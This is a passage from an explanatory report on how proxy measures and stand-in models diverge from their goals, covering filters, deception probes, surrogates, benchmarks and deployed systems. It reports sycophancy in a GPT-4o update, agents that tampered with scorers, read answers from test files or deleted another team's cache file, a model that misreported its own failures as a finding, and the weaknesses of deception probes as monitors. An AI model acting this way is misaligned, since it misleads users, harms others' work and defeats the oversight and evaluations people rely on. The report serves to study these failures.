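D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training the same model many times, changing only those random numbers. The table shows the average accuracy of two image classifiers, with the standard deviation across training runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

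| | Held-out images | Pixelated images | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 50 runs | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT, 30 runs | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between runs was up to 24 times larger on altered images than on held-out ones, and held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would do best on the altered images. But the average ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 56 percentage points on pixelated images, far more than it differed between runs. Most of that drop was common to every run, so underspecification explains only a small part of it.

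The problem also appeared in medical models, though the evidence is weaker. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied significantly more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Ten versions of a skin-disease model varied more within some skin types than overall. This greater variation was statistically significant for only one of the four skin types that D'Amour and colleagues tested (p = 0.03), and they call the analysis exploratory.

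D'Amour and colleagues found larger differences in an experiment with the BERT language model. They used five pretrained copies of it to train 100 versions of a model that judges how similar two sentences are. Each version's judgements correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between the gender a version associated with a profession and the share of women in that profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who chose a version by test score would have had little control over how strongly it used gender stereotypes.

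Two fracture detectors in *Elbow trauma in children* illustrate the practical consequence, although that study did not isolate the effect of random initialisation. Model 1's AUC fell from 0.983 on internal data to 0.916 on 120 patients from elsewhere, and Model 2's fell from 0.975 to 0.793. Among the outside patients, Model 1 missed 9 of 59 abnormal elbows and wrongly flagged 12 of 61 normal ones, while Model 2 missed 5 and wrongly flagged 32.

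### A toxicity score as a training target

In these medical and image studies, the researchers kept the models fixed and changed the data. A classifier can also become less useful when developers use its score to change another model. DeepMind researchers studied this in 2021, using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that is tiny by current standards. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to lower the scores its text received from Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They used three methods:

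- They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- They had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, they kept the lowest-scoring one.
- They steered the model's activations away from toxicity while it was writing, with the help of another small classifier.

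They evaluated the results by generating 25 continuations of each prompt and counting the prompts for which at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three methods | 8% | 1% |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their average toxicity ratings also fell, mostly in line with the automatic score. But the raters increasingly disagreed with Perspective about the texts it still scored as very toxic. After strong interventions, most continuations with a score above 0.75 were false positives.

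Part of this disagreement would arise even if the classifier's error rates had stayed the same. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of all texts are toxic, 91% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, that figure falls to 8%. Most of the remaining score then comes from the classifier's mistakes, and lowering it further means training on those mistakes. Welbl and colleagues thought it unclear whether further reductions in the score would make people find the text less toxic.

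Many of the mistakes involved particular groups. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering made the model worse at predicting text in general, but the decline was greater for text about women than about men, for text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well.

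The automatic score was also misleading about dialect. After filtering, 22% of prompts in African-American English led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two dialects similar average toxicity scores, 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they rated only 100 samples for each.

Prediction loss is a poor measure of this harm. If an output filter accepts at least a share ε of every kind of text, every document remains at least ε times as probable as it was before filtering. The loss per token (a word or word fragment) therefore rises by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the document's length in tokens. For example, a filter that rejected 99% of texts about women and accepted everything else would almost stop the model from writing about women, but it would raise the loss on a 100-token document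 by at most 0.046, which developers who looked only at the loss would hardly notice.

The experiment combines both causes of failure. Perspective's developers trained it on online comments, so text from a language model was outside its training data before anyone optimised against its scores. The interventions then used classifier scores to decide what the language model learned or said, and this worsened something the toxicity score does not measure. The result is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted features than to a score that rises while the measured quality falls.

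*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found similar damage and traced it to toxicity datasets in which African-American English and mentions of minorities often coincide with toxic labels. Classifiers still differ on what to remove. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for training data with three *guardrails*, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Three of the four training filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. The fourth agreed more, with chance-corrected scores of 0.25 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement is legitimate, because guardrails also cover privacy and political content. But a developer who trains on one filter's score can't assume that the result would score well on another.

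### Content filters and deception probes on unfamiliar data

A filter's block rate on harmful requests means little without its block rate on harmless ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) subtracts the second rate from the first, so a filter that blocks everything or nothing scores zero. The choice of harmless requests also affects the score, and the text filters in that study scored lower when those requests were deliberately difficult.

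*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested content filters on Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Each case paired a user's request with a reply, and the filter had to judge both. One filter judged 87% of entirely harmless pairs correctly but passed 25% of entirely harmful pairs as safe. Another, Llama Guard 3 8B, was wrong on more than 99% of the pairs that combined a harmless request with a harmful reply, often judging both parts safe.

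The researchers also ran the filters on the replies with and without the request. A harmful request made a filter more likely to label the reply harmful, even if the reply was safe. This shortcut would penalise a model for refusing properly. Harmless requests had little effect on the labels, so the shortcut explains wrongly flagged replies better than missed ones.

A single filter's scores can vary greatly between test sets. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 Vision scored between 41.7 and 81.1 on five sets of text replies. The paper's own filter also ranged from 69.6 to 91.9, so some of the variation comes from differences in how hard the test sets are.

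Probes for deceptive text have similar problems. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained linear probes to detect when an AI agent falsifies something, and applied them to the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it read records of a Gemini agent's work. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it missed many cases at the low false-alarm rates a monitor would need. The table compares the probe's errors with those of the first filter in *SEA-SafeguardBench*.

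| | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter, Southeast Asian languages | 25% of harmful pairs passed as entirely safe | 13% of harmless pairs |
| Falsification probe, looser threshold | 43.2% of agent runs with falsification | 2% of neutral turns |
| Falsification probe, stricter threshold | 81.1% of agent runs with falsification | 1% of neutral turns |

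AUC hides this weakness because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. A detector that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% could still have an AUC of 0.99. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn can be too high for long tasks. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a harmless run of 50 turns would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one.

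A probe can also fail on a different kind of deception from the one it was tuned on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found no universal detector. On one dataset the AUC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, as honest text usually got a higher deception score than deceptive text. Matching the probe to the type of deception raised the AUC to 0.697, but this requires auditors to know which type to expect, and the probe would still rank about three in ten pairs of honest and deceptive texts the wrong way round. Probes can transfer well, though, as Smith and colleagues' linear probe for harmful requests had worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar prompts.

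### When accuracy carries over to new data

Held-out accuracy is often a good guide to accuracy on other data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared a wide range of models on everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. Models that were more accurate on the original data were usually more accurate on new data too. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a dataset of tissue samples.

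Miller and colleagues' results are compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' because Miller's group compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour's compared runs with almost identical held-out accuracy. A 10-point lead on held-out data is therefore much better evidence that a model will also lead on new data than a 0.1-point lead is. A correlation between models also doesn't mean that each model keeps its accuracy on new data, because every model could get worse while their order stays the same.

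Some medical models keep most of their accuracy on external data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies published between 2022 and 2025. A chest-scan model's AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 on external data, and a commercial prostate-cancer detector's fell from 0.95 to 0.91. For a model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions, the external AUC was 0.933 when its training included generated images and 0.836 when it did not. Six studies are too few to estimate how often models fail, but they show that not all medical AI models lose as much accuracy as the COVID-19 detectors did.

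The correlation can also reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the models with the best held-out accuracy perform worst on new data. Shortcuts can have the same effect. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, many popular benchmarks show a positive correlation because their new data do not include the changes that would make a shortcut harmful.

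An overall score can also hide a reversal in part of the data. Suppose Model A is right on 90% of the old images and Model B on 80%. Of 1,000 new images, 900 are ordinary, and both models are as accurate on these as before. On the other 100, where a shortcut fails, A gets 20 right and B gets 70. Model A still scores higher overall, by 830 to 790, although it is much worse for the patients in the smaller group.

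*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* found such groups in widely used benchmarks. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, lead researcher Salaudeen trained thousands of models and searched for new examples that the models with the best original accuracy tended to get wrong. Such a search tends to find examples that are just hard or mislabelled, so the researchers separated those out. The remaining groups shared recognisable content.

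*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data also fail when the data contain strong accidental correlations between groups and labels. On subsets without such correlations, the methods' predictions ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

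## Stand-in models compared with the models they imitate

A model can also be trained to reproduce another model's answers. A *surrogate*, or stand-in, is a model that people study or run in place of another. An auditor may explain a complicated classifier with a simple formula that imitates it. A researcher who can't see inside a closed model may examine an open one and hope that the findings carry over. A developer may want a copy that costs less to run. These purposes can overlap. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes 8,922 simple models, one per medical code, trained to reproduce a complex model's predictions. It suggests that experts might prefer to use the simple models if they perform well enough.

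*Fidelity* here means agreement with the original model over a stated set of inputs. Suppose a content filter blocks requests for weapon recipes in plain language or coded slang, and a stand-in blocks only the plain ones. If 10 of 1,000 ordinary messages are coded requests, the two filters agree on 99% of the messages. They agree on 60% of messages on a forum where 40 of every 100 are coded requests, and on 0% of a set containing only coded requests.

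In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found gaps between simplified models and the originals, which were small language models that had learned to close brackets in the right order. They compressed the vectors that determine which earlier brackets a model attends to, in some cases to only four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified and original models made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Another simplification was faithful except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original. Judging the original by these stand-ins would have underestimated its accuracy in the first case and overestimated it in the second.

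### Explanations of a single prediction

Some stand-ins have to match the original model only near one input, such as a rejected loan application. LIME generates many altered copies of the input, records the original model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those predictions. The weights serve as an explanation of which features mattered.

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested how well simple local models match a neural network near the input being explained. The network classified points on a plane, and Burger picked 50 points where it was almost undecided. For each one, Burger fitted a simple stand-in to 3,000 random alterations of the point and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over all test points, but 0.109 within 0.3 of the original point. Only 4.3% of the test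 points were that close, so the region being explained had little effect on the average.

Burger also scored each stand-in against a constant guess, much as FVE does. The average score was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the original point. Burger chose points on the network's decision boundary, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

The altered copies can also describe impossible cases. In the census records that Burger used next, capital gains and capital losses can't be negative and are often zero. If both are zero, adding normally distributed noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of the copies. Burger found impossible values in about 73% of copies, and preserving the correlations between features didn't help. A stand-in fitted to such copies partly imitates the original's behaviour on people who could not exist. LIME's own sampling, which Burger tested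 on features that excluded capital gains and losses, produced impossible values in only 0.2% of copies, but an anomaly detector flagged 36% of its copies as unusual, compared with 10% of real records.

Equally faithful stand-ins can give different explanations. When Burger shuffled each feature separately among the real records used for fitting, the stand-in's error on similar people barely changed, from 0.0064 to 0.0066, but the most important feature changed for 20% of the people. Drawing a new sample alone changed it for 8%. Agreement with the original model's outputs therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

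### Matching the network but not the data

A stand-in can also match a model closely but predict the real outcome much less well than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured a linear stand-in's fidelity as the share of the variance in a neural network's predictions that the stand-in reproduces, using the same formula as FVE. On medical insurance data, the network explained 87% of the variance in real costs. The stand-in had a fidelity of 0.92 but explained only 67%, less than the 78% explained by an ordinary linear model trained on the costs themselves.

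The stand-in lost the non-linear part of the network's predictions, which was the network's advantage over simple models. That doesn't explain why the stand-in did worse than the ordinary linear model. If a network predicted average costs perfectly, with enough data the best linear fit to its predictions would also be the best linear fit to the costs. The drop from 78% to 67% must therefore come from the network's errors or from the details of fitting and testing, and it may not occur with other networks.

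Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes, and tested the network and its stand-in on the remaining districts.

| Districts by income | Fidelity | Network's error | Stand-in's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Fidelity was almost the same in the middle and at the top, but the stand-in predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle and better at the top. Where fidelity was lowest, the stand-in was still worse than the network, but by less than in the middle. Fidelity therefore did not indicate which model predicted prices better.

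These experiments compare finished stand-ins and don't follow one through training. They show that fidelity can be a poor proxy for accuracy, but not that increasing fidelity reduces accuracy.

### Open models in place of closed ones

Most tools for studying a model's internals require its weights, which the developers of many leading models don't release. Researchers at Meta tested whether open models can take their place. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, at three main levels:

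- *Prediction fidelity* is observational. For a true-or-false question, the researchers compute each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". They then calculate the squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds.
- *Attribution fidelity* is causal. The researchers delete one sentence or word from the prompt, record how much the log-odds change, and correlate these changes between models.
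- *Mechanistic fidelity* is structural. It compares what happens inside the models, so both must be open.

Suppose two models are given a two-sentence passage and both give log-odds of 3 for the same answer. Deleting the first sentence lowers only Model A's log-odds to 0, and deleting the second lowers only Model B's to 0. The models agree on the answer but rely on different sentences.

Part of the mechanistic comparison follows from how a model computes its answer. The log-odds are the product of the final activation with a fixed direction v, so if a deletion changes the activation by Δz,

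change in log-odds = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them)

A deletion can therefore move the activation equally far in two models, but towards "true" in one and "false" in the other. The researchers compared the size and direction of these shifts, along with *attention*, the weight a model gives each part of the prompt while processing it. The table shows the median results on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of true-or-false questions about short passages.

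| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.72 |
| Attributions, deleting sentences | 0.45 |
| Attributions, deleting single words | 0.17 |
| Average attention | 0.90 |
| Size of the activation's change | 0.84 |
| Alignment of the change with v | 0.20 |

The first three rows cover all pairs of models, and the last three cover pairs of open models. Neither similar predictions nor similar internals guaranteed similar attributions. One model's average attention explained only 0.2% of the variance in another model's attributions. Attention can't be negative, so it might indicate the size of a sentence's effect but not its direction. However, it explained only 20% of the variance in the size of the effects. Random variation between runs was too small to account for the low attribution fidelity.

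Prediction fidelity also exceeded attribution fidelity in most comparisons on three other benchmarks, which test pronoun resolution, logical inference and reading comprehension. Two models that answer most questions correctly will both have high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", so their predictions correlate strongly even if they agree on nothing else. Among questions whose correct answer was "true" and which both models got right, median prediction fidelity was only 0.21, while attribution fidelity was 0.56. Higher prediction fidelity on the full benchmarks therefore doesn't by itself show that models agree on answers but not on reasons. Prediction fidelity across all questions is still useful for choosing a stand-in, because it ranked pairs of models in nearly the same order as attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94).

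An open model can also help identify the questions on which its explanations are likely to transfer to another model. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, that sentence was also the most influential for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer was not a useful guide to whether its explanation would transfer.

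This method works least well for errors, which auditors often most want to explain. On the favourable questions where one of six hosted models was wrong and Qwen was right, the match was only 40–49%. The tests also require log-probabilities, so Chlenski and colleagues could not include the Claude and GPT-5 models, whose developers don't provide them.

### A certificate for SAE stand-ins

A language model that runs on an SAE's reconstruction of an activation, instead of the activation itself, is also a stand-in. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derived a guarantee that links such a stand-in to the original. With a chosen probability, 95% in their experiments,

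original's average loss ≤ stand-in's loss + loss gap + coverage penalty + sampling margin

Loss measures, in bits, how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss gap is the average absolute difference between the stand-in's loss and the loss of the model it imitates. The coverage penalty accounts for text that activates latents absent from a separate calibration sample. The sampling margin shrinks as the test set grows.

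The guarantee assumes that the model and SAE stay fixed and that the test sequences are independent samples from the same source as the text the guarantee will cover. The calibration data must be separate from the test data. The loss must also have an upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix each model's predictions half and half with uniform guessing.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 5,008 test sequences, the four terms of the bound were about 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 1.06 bits, which add up to 8.24. The bound is informative because uniform guessing would have a loss of 16.97 bits. But it is fairly loose, since the original's measured loss was 5.30 bits and a direct bound computed without the SAE was 5.59. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is better for certifying the original. They instead use their certificate to test whether the stand-in preserves enough of the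 original's predictions to give a bound below 16.97.

That is a weak requirement. At layer 20, the certificate passed a stricter version of the test with 450,000 sequences, although the stand-in and the original agreed on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. At layer 30 they agreed 67% of the time. Stand-ins at layers 4 to 16 could not have passed with any amount of data. These results may understate what the SAEs can do, because the experiments kept only 64 latents active per input and the Llama SAEs normally use 192.

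The certificate also depends on the text. It remained informative when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens with random ones, but not on entirely random text. Since it bounds only an average loss, an SAE that erased a rare sign of danger could pass. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the certificate doesn't cover what latents mean or cause.

### Outputs, reasons and the world

A stand-in can be faithful to a model's *outputs*, to its *reasons* or to the *world*, and different safety uses need different kinds of fidelity. A stand-in that is faithful to the outputs gives the same answers as the model. One that is faithful to the reasons also depends on the same parts of the input or, by a stricter standard, computes its answers in the same way. One that is faithful to the world gives correct answers, whether or not the original model does.

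| Use | What the stand-in must match | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Running a cheaper copy of a content filter | Outputs, including on rare dangerous messages | Compare both filters' decisions on such messages |
| Explaining why a model flagged a patient | The original's response to each feature | Change the feature and query the original |
| Arguing that a model has no deceptive mechanism | The original's internal computation | Intervene on the original's activations |
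| Finding out which patients are at risk | The world | Compare predictions with later outcomes |

A cheap copy of a filter also copies the filter's mistakes, so even perfect agreement makes it only as safe as the original.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, and could only submit patient descriptions and receive predictions. It wrote formulas that reproduced the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, though a typical formula had 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in easily. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed copies. The prompt named the types of problem to look for, so this result doesn't show how well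 it would find an unexpected type.

The audit was much less reliable about patients, since an accurate description of a model includes the noise that the model has learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk more than expected. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

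Claims about a model's internal mechanisms are harder to check than claims about its behaviour, which Liu and Yang could check by querying the model itself. To trace how a language model reaches an answer, researchers sometimes build a *replacement model* with more readable components and train it to imitate the original. Šekrst and Geld point out that the resulting explanation is primarily an explanation of the replacement. Two models can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms, so matching outputs can't show that the readable components correspond to anything in the original.

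When researchers find a mechanism in the stand-in, they can make the corresponding change in the original and see whether its output changes as predicted, but if they find none, they have nothing to test in this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that finding no deception mechanism in a stand-in doesn't show that the original has none. They suggest training stand-ins to respond as the original does when researchers swap internal values between inputs, and looking for a mathematical limit on how much the two models' computations can differ at a given reconstruction quality.

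## Observations of systems in use

Once a system is in use, people can check its scores against what happens to the patients, users or employers who depend on it. The cases below all involve a gap between a proxy and its purpose, but the cause of the gap is much clearer in some cases than in others.

### A health-risk score that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so many systems buy software that scores every patient's risk, and they offer places to those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used product of this kind. The true objective was to find the patients who most needed help, and the proxy was predicted health costs.

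The researchers obtained the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital, along with their later costs, diagnoses and test results. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the software predicted its target well for both groups. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the hospital's threshold for automatic enrolment, which only the top 3% reached, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

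The software did not use race as an input. The gap arose because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because they have less access to care. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost therefore gives a sick Black patient the same score as a healthier white patient.

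To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Since the number of places was fixed, the software had selected fewer than half as many Black patients as the simulation did.

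They also trained new models on the same records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the models predicted total cost, and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer then repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and a label that combined cost and health reduced this gap by 84%.

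Only the label changed, so this is good evidence that the label caused much of the gap. Harder optimisation did not cause it, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked Black patients too low. Cost was a poor proxy from the start, and checking the accuracy of the cost predictions could not have revealed that.

The researchers counted recorded diagnoses, which are also an imperfect measure of illness, but if doctors diagnose Black patients less often, the true gap is wider than the audit found. Test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that the Black patients' illnesses were less well controlled.

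The true objective is harder to determine. A health system that runs the programme to save money might regard cost as the right target, in which case the software worked as intended. Even if the aim is to help people in need, the sickest patients may not benefit most from the programme, and the audit did not measure who would.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked in testing

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the failure.

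OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

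Giving a useful signal more weight can change which reply training favours, even if no signal becomes less accurate. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a quarter of the total reward, the candid reply has the higher total reward, 0.80 to 0.68. If approval makes up half, the flattering reply does, 0.75 to 0.60.

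OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

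User complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring revealed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Approval ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this view, the A/B tests may have correctly measured what users liked at first without capturing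 what served them later.

The episode resembles the falling part of the overoptimisation curves seen in simulations, but comparing only two versions can't show whether there was a peak, or where. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over qualitative warnings even when the metrics look good. The commitment may matter more than the tests, because a sycophancy score is also a proxy and covers only one known fault.

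### Benchmark scores and real work

Developers and buyers compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which a computer can usually grade. The research group Epoch AI combines many of these scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by hand.

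In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model's score is the share of requirements it meets from a list that would also apply to a human employee. Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to a model that scored 100%. In the first round of testing, in October 2026, the best models reached 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in the second round, in November, met the employee standard.

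| | Benchmark index | Hand-graded work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | roughly tied | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | roughly tied | 82% |

In October the index was a fair guide to which models would do equally well on Epoch's tasks, but in November it did not reflect a 17-point difference between models.

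Hong and colleagues describe errors that an automatic grader could easily miss. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 designed a chart with far too much information, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why benchmarks overstate practical ability. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Neither reason fully explains why two models with equal index scores differ by 17 points. A single index can also hide different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software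 engineering.

Model rankings also depend on which tasks are tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. The November result is still good evidence that models with equal index scores can perform differently in a particular workplace, but it doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better at professional work in general.

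### How often agents cheat

A model can also pass a task's checks without doing what the task was for. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model works as an agent in 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

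GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The differences among the models that cheated least are less certain than the gap between them and the models that cheated most, because a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

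Cheating probably doesn't explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's index score overstated its performance on Epoch's tasks, since the model cheated less than Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's scenarios. But cheating can severely distort other benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the records of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. Telling models not to cheat, and warning them of the consequences, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more.

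Cheating rates also depend on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. The share that cheated was 33% when the record was empty and 94% when it contained a cheat that had passed. A model that rarely cheats alone may therefore cheat much more in a team. Measured rates also depend on how researchers detect cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable.

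### Pretraining loss as a limit on AI development

Another proposal would use a fidelity proxy to regulate AI development itself. *Pretraining* is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token of text. Its *loss* is its log loss on these predictions. *Perplexity* expresses the same quantity as a number of equally likely options:

perplexity = e^loss

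GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test set, so on average it was as uncertain as when choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most methods for improving AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If so, the quality of that predictor is the thing to track. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

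Time also appears to be short. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 per year. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross any of them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

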